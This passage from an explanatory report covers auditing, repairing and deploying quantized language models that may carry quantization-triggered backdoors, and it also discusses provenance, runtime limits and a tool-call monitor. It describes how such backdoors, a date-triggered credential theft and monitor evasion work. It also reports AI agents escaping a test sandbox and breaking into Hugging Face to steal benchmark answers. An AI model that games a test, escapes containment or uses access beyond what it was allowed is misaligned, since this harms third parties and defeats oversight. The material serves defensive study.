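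For an auditor, directed search is mainly a stress test. Running it on the suspect model and the control with the same requests and limits would show whether the suspect is unusually easy to push into disagreement. The method needs two copies of the model in memory and takes about ten seconds per adjustment on two older data-centre graphics cards. At that speed, 50 requests with 200 adjustments each would take about 28 hours.

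### A paired audit of adapters

Li and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that paired testing can detect tampering. They tested it on the malicious adapters whose decisions changed when the base model was quantized. These adapters filtered unsafe requests, labelled the sentiment of financial text or chose functions for an agent. In full precision, they behaved much like the benign adapters they came from.

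The auditor in this experiment had a set of probes, which are inputs with known correct answers. There were 60 probes for each correct answer, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The auditor ran each adapter on the probes with the full-precision base model and again with the quantized one, using identical prompts and deterministic decoding. For each group of 60, the auditor then calculated the share of probes that the adapter answered correctly in full precision but incorrectly after quantization. The adapter failed if this share exceeded a set tolerance in any group.

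Errors that quantization corrected did not count in the adapter's favour, because an attacker could otherwise have offset harmful new mistakes with improvements elsewhere. The auditor also did not need to know which decision the attacker wanted to change.

Li and colleagues repeated the audit with 100 batches of probes for each combination of the three tasks and five 4-bit quantizers. The audit detected the malicious adapter every time in 14 of the 15 combinations and 99% of the time in the other. The only false alarms came with the AWQ quantizer, where the audit rejected the honest finance adapter in 4% of batches and the honest function-choosing adapter in 1%.

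These rates describe how reliably the audit recognised a few adapters. The 100 batches tested the same adapters repeatedly, so they don't show how well the audit would perform on 100 different attacks. The attacks also had large effects, changing nearly half or more of the targeted decisions in every combination.

The tolerances were fairly loose, at 12.5% for the safety filter and 50% for the other two tasks. Tolerances sometimes have to be loose for honest adapters to pass. AWQ, for example, lowered the honest finance adapter's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 95.6 to 78.7. But a loose tolerance can also let a weaker attack pass. In an 8-bit format outside the audit, the malicious safety filter wrongly approved 12.2% of the targeted requests, up from 7.3% in full precision, and an increase of that size would probably have passed. The significance test and the comparison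 with a control can detect smaller changes than a fixed tolerance can, if the auditor has enough prompts.

Another limit is that the audit of the function-choosing adapter covered only the eight most frequent eligible functions. An organisation would want to add any rarely used function that could do serious damage, such as one that deletes records or sends money.

### What the comparison misses

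A paired test finds differences between formats, so it cannot find a backdoor that behaves the same way in all of them. Li and colleagues built an ordinary malicious safety filter for comparison. It approved 94% of the targeted requests in full precision and in every 4-bit format, so a test that looked only for changes in that rate would have missed it. The auditor therefore also has to check the outputs against correct answers, which would have exposed this filter.

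The comparison also misses a backdoor that needs both quantization and a trigger, like those in Liu and Yan's agents, if no prompt contains the trigger. The figure of 2,995 prompts applies only to behaviour that appears on at least 0.1% of prompts of the kinds tested.

Finally, the staging environment may differ from production without anyone noticing. A server may quantize weights while loading them, an administrator may change the KV cache to save memory, or a replacement machine may have a different graphics card. File hashes would not reveal these changes. Replaying a sample of production requests in staging can help detect them, since an unexpected number of differences between the outputs suggests that the two setups no longer match.

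A model might one day help detect such a mismatch. In November 2026, Dai and Fan (*Do You Feel Dizzy?*) modified two small models and trained them to report which of nine numeric formats they were running in. The modified Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly in 99.9% of trials and the modified Llama-3.2-3B in 98.9%. The unmodified Qwen model was right 11.5% of the time, which is close to chance. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) also reports that models' answers about their own quantization were no better than chance.

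The technique is not yet a dependable check on production. It needs separate calibration for each kind of hardware and software, and it was unreliable with common mixed formats such as Q4_K_M. It also requires changes to the model, and the changed model then needs its own audit. An organisation could add the feature to a model it already trusts, but a report from an untrusted model would be weak evidence, since its publisher could have trained it to give any answer.

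## What to do when two formats disagree

A staging test may show that a model refuses a request in one numeric format and complies with it in another. Rounding may have damaged the model by accident, the software may have a fault, or someone may have planted behaviour that appears only after quantization. Five checks, done in order, help an auditor tell these causes apart. The organisation should keep the quantized version out of service during the checks.

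### Rerunning the test and changing the software

The auditor first reruns the prompts on which the formats disagreed, with the same settings, batch size and hardware. A difference that appears in only some runs is probably numerical noise affecting a choice between tokens with nearly equal scores. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports running one model on a question about the 1966 World Cup in three configurations. The token scores differed across all three, but the predicted token changed in only one.

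*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to measure how much noise is normal. The method keeps the weights and numeric format fixed while varying the graphics card, the number of cards that share the work, and the inference software. The resulting spread sets the range of harmless variation, and a difference well outside that range needs another explanation. A difference that disappears on one rerun may still be real, because some planted behaviour appears only occasionally.

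If the difference persists, the auditor runs the same quantized weights in another program. Good behaviour there suggests a fault in the first program, as with the 4-bit Llama 3.3 70B that did far worse in vLLM than in Transformers. Such faults are common enough to rule out early. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 cases in which inference software gave wrong results without reporting an error. About 81% of the causes were mistakes in the serving program, the model's definition or settings (including chat templates), or low-level routines, and the other 19% were purely numerical.

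The output can suggest whether a software fault or planted behaviour caused the disagreement. Of 102 bugs with unexpected output in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), 36% produced garbled characters and 20% produced meaningless text. Planted behaviour is usually fluent, because garbled output would be easy to notice. But a software fault can also produce fluent text that is just less accurate, so fluent output doesn't rule out a fault.

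If no second program can read the quantized file, the auditor can run a 16-bit copy of the rounded weights instead. If the copy also misbehaves, the rounded weights are probably the cause; otherwise, it is probably the software that runs the quantized file. The test is less clear for methods such as LLM.int8(), which also round activations, because the copy does not reproduce that step. Two programs can also share a faulty routine or the wrong chat template, so agreement between them is good evidence against a software fault but not proof.

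### Changing the quantizer

The third check is to convert the full-precision weights with a different quantizer. Repeating the original conversion with another tool is also worthwhile, in case the first tool is faulty or compromised.

A difference that disappears under another quantizer depends on how the first one rounded the weights, but it could be either accidental or planted. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested a tampered Qwen2.5-3B that inserted a brand name into 96% of its answers in INT8, 75% in NF4 and none in FP4. An auditor who switched from NF4 to FP4, both 4-bit formats, would no longer have seen the insertions.

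The planted effect can even reverse in another format. Dardini and colleagues tampered with a small Llama model to make it lean to the political right in INT8. On a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values lean right, it scored 1.29 in INT8 but 0.88 in NF4. A quantizer that gives acceptable results may solve the immediate problem, but it does not show that the model is free of tampering.

### Comparing with the control and looking for a pattern

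Next, the auditor puts a trusted control model through the same conversion. If the control changes in the same way, the likely cause is ordinary rounding or a software fault. If only the suspect model changes, the cause is particular to that model, such as a planted behaviour or a fine-tune that happens to be fragile.

Seo and colleagues found that clean versions of four small models complied with at most 2% of harmful requests in any format tested. Tampered versions of the same models complied with 78–92% on average after quantization, depending on the model and the attack. A large difference between formats doesn't prove tampering on its own, though, because ordinary quantization can also make a model refuse far less often.

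Internal measurements add some evidence if a matching clean model exists. In three comparisons, Seo and colleagues found that rounding errors in the tampered models' internal outputs were 15–21% larger than in the clean ones. A single direction also held 32–40% of the errors' energy, compared with 16–25% in the clean models. Disagreement concentrated in a few layers is weak evidence of tampering, because Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in untampered models.

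The last check is whether the flips share a direction or a topic. In the invented example of 2,000 harmful requests, the suspect model lost 50 refusals at 4 bits and gained 10. If the requests were split equally among 20 topics and the lost refusals fell at random, each topic would have two or three on average, with about a 6% chance that some topic had eight or more. Eight in one topic would be only mildly suspicious, but 35 would be very hard to attribute to chance.

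A cluster that isn't due to chance may still be innocent, because a model may be less certain about one topic than the others, and uncertain answers flip more easily. The control helps here too, since a topic that is difficult for both models should produce flips in both. The content of the changed answers is often more informative than their number. Rounding can easily weaken refusals in general, but it is unlikely to make a model promote one brand or send data to one address.

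All five checks may still leave a general loss of refusals in one model unexplained. Dardini and colleagues point out that people can easily dismiss targeted failures as ordinary model limitations. The checks also cannot show who tampered with a model, because the publisher may have received it in that state.

### How ReQOR repairs a quantized model

Some researchers try to remove the harmful behaviour and keep the quantized model. The early methods were for image classifiers. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) sometimes rounds to a value other than the nearest one. *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects the quantized model's activations. Language models are harder to repair because errors can build up from one generated token to the next.

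ReQOR separately repairs each module of a language model, meaning each layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A quantized module's output differs from the full-precision version's partly because of the module's own rounding and partly because earlier modules have changed its input. To isolate the effect of the module's own rounding, ReQOR feeds both versions the same input and subtracts one output from the other.

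The inputs come from running the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts, with up to 16 generated tokens for each. This gives a large set of differences for every module. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then finds the main directions of these differences. The repaired module computes:

r(z) = q(z) + (f(z) − q(z))P

In this formula, z is the module's input, q(z) is the quantized module's output, f(z) is the full-precision module's output, and r(z) is the repaired output. P is a projection matrix that keeps only the part of the difference along the chosen directions.

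Suppose a module outputs (2.0, 1.0) in full precision and (1.4, 0.9) after quantization, a difference of (0.6, 0.1). If the main direction lies along the first coordinate, P keeps only (0.6, 0) of that difference. Adding this to the quantized output gives (2.0, 0.9), which matches the full-precision result in the first coordinate and still has a small rounding error of 0.1 in the second.

Because the modules are linear, ReQOR can calculate the correction in advance and store it as an adapter, so the running system does not need the full-precision model. The method also requires no further training and no examples of the harmful behaviour.

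The effect of restoring directions depends heavily on which ones are chosen. In one tampered Gemma model, restoring the 32 main directions in each module cut compliance with harmful requests from 89% to 0%. Restoring 32 random directions from the same set of differences lowered it only to 85%.

Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three attacks and three formats (INT8, NF4 and FP4). The planted behaviours were inserting a brand name, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Under one attack, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 0% of harmful requests in full precision, 82% on average after quantization and 0% after repair. The weakest result was for a tampered Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused no harmless requests in full precision but still refused 31% in INT8 after repair.

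ReQOR also corrects ordinary rounding loss. Across clean quantized versions of the four models, it raised the average score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 59.3% to 60.7%. So a difference that disappears after repair is not evidence of tampering.

### Noise, QVec, QuantGuard and FlipGuard

The simplest alternative is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which can disrupt an attack that depends on exactly how each weight rounds. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001, one attack still succeeded on 48% of test prompts, down from 90% without noise. At 0.01, the models were reduced to guessing on MMLU. The best level in these tests was 0.001, but a defender who doesn't know the attack would have trouble choosing it.

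*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) describes QVec, which measures how far quantization moves each weight and shifts the original weight a fraction of that distance in the opposite direction. The software then quantizes the shifted weights. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.26 would normally round up to 0.3, a move of 0.04. With a fraction of 0.3, QVec lowers the weight by 0.012 to 0.248, which rounds down to 0.2. When weights are spread evenly between allowed values, a fraction of 0.3 changes the rounded value of about 23% of them, which helps explain why QVec can reduce accuracy.

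*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents QuantGuard, which uses optimisation to adjust the rounding while keeping the model's outputs close to the original's. FlipGuard modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors.

Seo and colleagues compared these methods with two versions of ReQOR, one restoring every direction it found and one restoring only 32 per module. The table averages their results over the 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour. Attack success is the percentage of test prompts that produced the planted behaviour. The last column gives results for a separate attack, from *Widening the Gap*, in the eight tests where the attack worked.

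| Method | Average attack success | Worst combination | Change in MMLU (points) | Success of separate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 53.4% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Noise (0.001) | 1.0% | 10.9% | −0.7 | 58.7% |
| QVec | 0.9% | 6.2% | −6.9 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 2.3% | 63.0% | +0.3 | 69.4% |
| FlipGuard | 6.7% | 33.1% | −1.9 | Not tested |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.9% | 11.3% | +2.2 | 0.3% |
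| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1.7% | 11.8% | +1.3 | 6.9% |

Well-chosen noise worked about as well as the full version of ReQOR against the three main attacks, though the noise reduced accuracy somewhat. The 63% attack success rate against QuantGuard came from one combination involving Gemma, and the rate was below 4% in all the others. ReQOR's clearest advantage is on the separate attack, where the other methods tested barely helped.

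The comparison may be somewhat unfair to QVec and FlipGuard, because Seo and colleagues used one fixed setting for each. Yang and colleagues' procedure tries several settings and rejects those that lose too much accuracy, so QVec might lose less accuracy with it than the table shows. Seo and colleagues also did not test for insecure code, one of the behaviours that Zheng and colleagues report suppressing with QuantGuard.

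### Repairing, rejecting or deploying the tested format

All these repairs depend on the full-precision model being benign. ReQOR copies part of that model's behaviour, so it can also copy a fault. One tampered Gemma model already complied with 67% of harmful requests in full precision, and its INT8 version complied with 71% after repair. Seo and colleagues left this case out of their averages. An ordinary backdoor that works in full precision could survive in the same way. An organisation that has only quantized files cannot use ReQOR.

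ReQOR also assumes that harmless prompts reveal the differences that matter. An attacker who knew the method might design a backdoor that barely changes how the model processes such prompts. Seo and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

Running the full-precision version that passed the audit is often simpler than repairing a quantized one. The four models in the main tests averaged 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. Their quantized versions averaged 2.81 GiB, but the full ReQOR repair increased this to 4.90 GiB, which removes the memory saving over 16 bits. The 32-direction version of the repair needs only 2.90 GiB but is less reliable. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it left compliance with harmful requests at 22% in NF4 and 29% in FP4 under the separate attack.

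If the checks point to planted behaviour, the organisation should normally reject the model in every format. Whoever planted it may have planted another behaviour that works in full precision and went undetected in the audit. If a fine-tuner or repackager did the tampering, the original developer's release may still be usable if it passes its own audit.

Repair makes more sense for a trusted model with ordinary rounding loss, although a different quantizer or a few more bits per weight may make it unnecessary. If the cause remains unclear, the decision should depend on what the model can do. A small unexplained loss of refusals may be tolerable in a tool that sorts documents, but not in an agent with access to passwords. Any repaired model is a new configuration, so the organisation has to test it again in staging before using it.

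## Provenance, signing, runtime limits and official guidance

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and every change made to it. This record helps an organisation confirm that it is running the model it audited, and shows who handled the model earlier. A model with perfect records can still behave badly, so organisations also need to limit what it can do while it runs.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

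Before uploading a model, a developer can calculate a hash of each file and publish it. A downloader who gets the same hash has the same bytes, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern algorithm such as SHA-256. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. Someone who takes over the developer's account on a hub can replace both the file and the hash beside it.

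A digital signature protects against this. The developer lists the hashes of all the files and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder signed exactly those files. An attacker who controls only the hub account can't sign a changed file, though one who steals the key can.

Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces the risk of stolen keys. It gives a developer who logs in with an existing account a certificate that lasts only minutes, and it records each signature in a public log. The developer has no permanent key to protect and can check the log for signatures someone else made in their name. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a working group on AI security and supports a signing format for models. One signature can cover the whole released artefact, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template.

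A signature identifies the signer but does not show that the signer is honest. The impostor repository that copied an OpenAI release in May 2026 could have carried a valid signature from the account that uploaded it. Downloaders therefore have to check that the signature comes from the developer they expect.

Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes the file's bytes, so the developer's signature no longer matches and cannot link it to the developer. The repackager can sign the new file, but that proves only who published it. A build attestation, which is a signed statement of how a file was made, would give the hash of the 16-bit source, the quantizer with its version and settings, and the hash of the 4-bit result. Software developers already use such statements under the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework, which Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* discusses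 in connection with AI models.

| Evidence | What a successful check establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has the same bytes as the one the publisher hashed | Who made the file |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key or account signed those bytes | Whether the signer is honest and careful |
| Build attestation | The signer states that the file came from a certain source by a certain process | Whether the statement is true, and how either file behaves |

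### Linking a quantized file to its source

Few repackagers now provide a signed link between their files and the originals. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, sets out a format for such links. Under a related proposal, the repackager would sign an attestation that points to the developer's own signature, and the hub would check the chain of signatures when the file is uploaded. Downloaders would see a label such as "verified" or "unverified" next to a quantized model.

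The word "verified" could mislead people, because the hub would have checked only the signatures and hashes. A dishonest repackager could still alter the weights and sign a false description of the process, though the signature would at least tie that description to an account.

An auditor can test the description by repeating the conversion. If the process always gives the same result and the attestation lists everything that affects it, the two files should match byte for byte. Developers call this a reproducible build. The attestation would have to include the calibration data and the choice of which weights get more bits, since these caused much of the innocent variation that Wang and Buyya found between publishers. Without those details, an auditor can conclude very little from a mismatch. Exact matches may also be difficult to get with quantizers that run on graphics cards, where small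 arithmetic differences can change some of the rounded values.

Even an exact match does not show that the quantized model is safe. If the developer has put a quantization-conditioned backdoor in the full-precision weights, an honest conversion will activate it. The developer's signature would be valid, the repackager's attestation would be true, and an independent conversion would produce the same harmful file.

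An organisation can avoid the repackager by downloading the developer's original, checking its signature and quantizing it in-house. This is worthwhile because, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out, many local users run repackaged files, so a backdoor added by a repackager would reach the widest audience. In-house conversion requires a trustworthy conversion tool, preferably in a fixed version, and room for the full-precision weights, which take up 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters.

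The organisation still has to test the result in staging. It can then record the hash of the file that passed and configure its servers to load only that file.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Attackers can also break into the hub itself. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. This let them run code on one of the company's machines, collect credentials and move into several internal clusters over a weekend.

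Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to a later, more detailed account from the company, which Dubach summarises in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents also reached a small number of source-code repositories and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face's access controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one secret object that held 136 keys.

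Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications hosted on the site. It also checked its software packages and container images and found them clean. Dubach points out that the agents may still have had the access to alter a package, even though no altered package was released.

People who downloaded models that month therefore have no specific reason to distrust them. These agents were looking for test answers, but another intruder with similar access might replace a popular model. A signature made with a key that the hub never holds would expose the replacement. A hash that the hub displays, or a signature that it creates, would offer weaker protection because the intruder might be able to change that too.

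An organisation can reduce its exposure further by keeping its own copy of every approved model and deploying only those copies. This also protects it from publishers who replace files after an audit.

### Limiting what a model can do

Some protections work even when the audit has missed something. Under the principle of least privilege, a model gets only the access its task requires. A model that summarises contracts needs to read the contracts, but it does not need passwords, an email account or permission to run commands.

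SilentCall's agents uploaded the user's credentials when the date was in 2026. Runtime limits can prevent this theft even if no one knows the trigger or suspects a backdoor. If the agent's environment holds no credentials, there are none to steal. If the firewall permits connections only to a short list of approved servers, the upload fails.

Network restrictions can fail, as they did at OpenAI. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained to issue one fixed command is very unlikely to do this, but every permitted connection is a possible way out, so it makes sense to allow only those the task needs.

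Restrictions on access also do little about harmful answers. A coding assistant that writes insecure code, or a translator that confuses friend and enemy, causes harm through the output users asked for. Other people or programs have to check that output before anyone relies on it.

### Checking tool calls before they run

Software can inspect each of an agent's tool calls before carrying it out, which gives another chance to stop harm. People can review the calls too, but Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users may check every call at first, then switch to automatic approval once the agent has produced enough correct results.

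The researchers therefore built a two-stage automatic monitor. A small classifier with 66 million parameters first labels each call as safe, warning or critical. They trained it on 11,671 other tool calls, none of which contained the SilentCall command. In their recommended setup, only critical calls go on to a larger language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

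They tested several versions on 10,007 tool calls.

| Setup | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls blocked | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls only | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| GPT-5-nano judges critical calls only | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
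| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls only | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The classifier had already marked every malicious call as critical, so sending the judge the warnings as well only gave it more chances to block legitimate calls. The smallest judge made detection slightly worse by approving two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged.

A false-alarm rate of 1.73% is low for a single call but adds up over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 50 legitimate calls has a 58% chance of at least one wrongful block. GPT-5-nano reduces this to about 29%, but an organisation that uses it sends parts of its conversations to OpenAI, which may defeat the purpose of hosting a model in-house. The delays would probably be shorter in practice, because fewer calls would go to the judge in ordinary use than in the test, where the published rates imply that nearly a third of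 calls were malicious.

The perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor consistently caught one command, because every malicious call contained the same upload command in a different conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues give no confidence interval for this reason. The command may also have been unusually easy to recognise, since the name of its destination included "exfil", a common abbreviation for smuggling data out, and an attacker would presumably choose a less obvious name.

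Some evidence already suggests that disguise can defeat other monitors. Pallakonda and colleagues cite an attack by Zhang and Pei (2026) in which agents leaked users' data through calls that looked like ordinary document searches. Two tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop it. A monitor is therefore a useful addition to least privilege, but it does not justify giving an agent more access than it needs.

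### What official guidance recommends

Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), revised its guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026 with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six other agencies. The joint text, which New Zealand's agency (NCSC-NZ) distributes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, covers most of the measures described so far. The agencies advise organisations to check hashes and signatures, prefer file formats that cannot run code, limit software to the permissions it needs, and monitor inputs and outputs. They warn that hashes and signatures verify integrity only "against the source" and do not reveal changes made before publication.

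The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of approved model versions, and verifying and testing each new version before use. This is the closest the guidance comes to recommending that a model be tested in the numeric format in which it will be deployed. An organisation could reasonably treat a 4-bit copy as a new version, but the guidance never mentions quantization.

The agencies recommend compression, pruning and fine-tuning as ways to disrupt malicious modifications in a model. This is sensible advice against program code hidden in the weights, because changing the weights can corrupt the code. But quantization is a form of compression, and it could activate a dormant quantization-conditioned backdoor. An organisation that follows this advice should test the model again afterwards.

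In late July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA wants agencies to check whether they have enough information about a model's training data and training process. If they don't, CISA wants them to treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly.

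CISA treats AI models differently from other open-source software because a model's licence may be open while its training data is secret. For ordinary software, CISA's guide recommends judging a project by its code, community, conduct and default configuration, according to *Open source code just as secure as proprietary software*. Judging by code is a problem for an AI model because nobody can read the weights as they would read code.

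CISA and 17 partner agencies, including the NSA, also updated their advice that week on software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a product. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds fields for each component's hash, the signature of the person or organisation that wrote the list, and the stage of production at which they wrote it. The last field matters for quantized models because a list written before quantization would give the hash of a file that the organisation will never run.

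The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a companion list for AI systems in May. The group recommends recording each model's producer, version, hash, licence and known limitations, as well as its lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from, and any known derivatives. A repackager could use these fields to connect a 4-bit file to its 16-bit source.

These four publications are all advisory, so none of them requires testing a model in the format that will run. The G7 group and CISA both state that their lists create no new requirements. Bills of materials also depend on the supplier's honesty. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues in CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) that the G7's elements create visibility but "do not create assurance". A buyer still has to check that the list matches the system in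 production. The two may differ if, for example, the server quantizes the weights while loading them.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Some American politicians want restrictions based on where a model comes from. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees called for a ban on Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), reports that the chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using such models. They fear that the models will take years to remove if companies come to depend on them. They also want the United States to develop more open models.

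The limits of auditing lend some support to their view, because if no set of tests can rule out a backdoor, it is reasonable to consider who trained a model and which government could pressure them. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive terms, although nobody has shown that this was deliberate. In CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, Æva Black, who once led CISA's work on open-source software, welcomed the agency's advice on the risks of unverifiable open-weight models in sensitive networks. That advice concerns missing information about training, however, and would apply equally to an American model with undisclosed data.

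The opposing argument is that open weights let users check things that a closed service hides. CISA similarly argues that agencies can assess open-source code themselves instead of relying solely on the vendor's assurances. That reasoning applies only in part to AI models, but users of open weights have several advantages over customers of a closed service.

| | Open-weight model run in-house | Closed service |
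|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The user can fix it by its hash | The provider controls it |
| Weights | The user can scan them and compare them with a base model | The customer never sees them |
| Numeric format | The user chooses and tests it | The provider chooses it and may not disclose it |
| Data | Can stay on the user's own machines | Goes to the provider |
| Repackagers | May have altered the file | Have no role |
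| Repairs | The user must find and install them | The provider can fix every customer's service at once |

The value of these advantages depends on how much work the user does. Someone who runs a popular 4-bit file without checking it knows no more about the model than a closed provider's customer knows about theirs, and must also trust whoever repackaged it. A closed provider also has a contract with its customers and a reputation to protect, while the account behind a quantized file may be anonymous.

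Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion shows another benefit of open weights. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, without sending any of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company's systems. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to vet a capable model that they can run on their own machines before they need it. Under the proposed ban, a federal contractor would have to use a non-Chinese model for this, which might be less capable.

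A ban would reduce dependence on one group of publishers, but it would not make the remaining models trustworthy. An American model can be trained on poisoned data, be altered by a malicious repackager or lose its refusals in an ordinary conversion. Running a Chinese model without internet access largely prevents it from sending data abroad, but it can still write flawed code.

A ban would also be hard to enforce without reliable provenance. A contractor may buy a product built on an American company's fine-tuned model without knowing that the base model was Chinese. The lineage field in the G7 list could reveal this, but suppliers don't have to fill it in.
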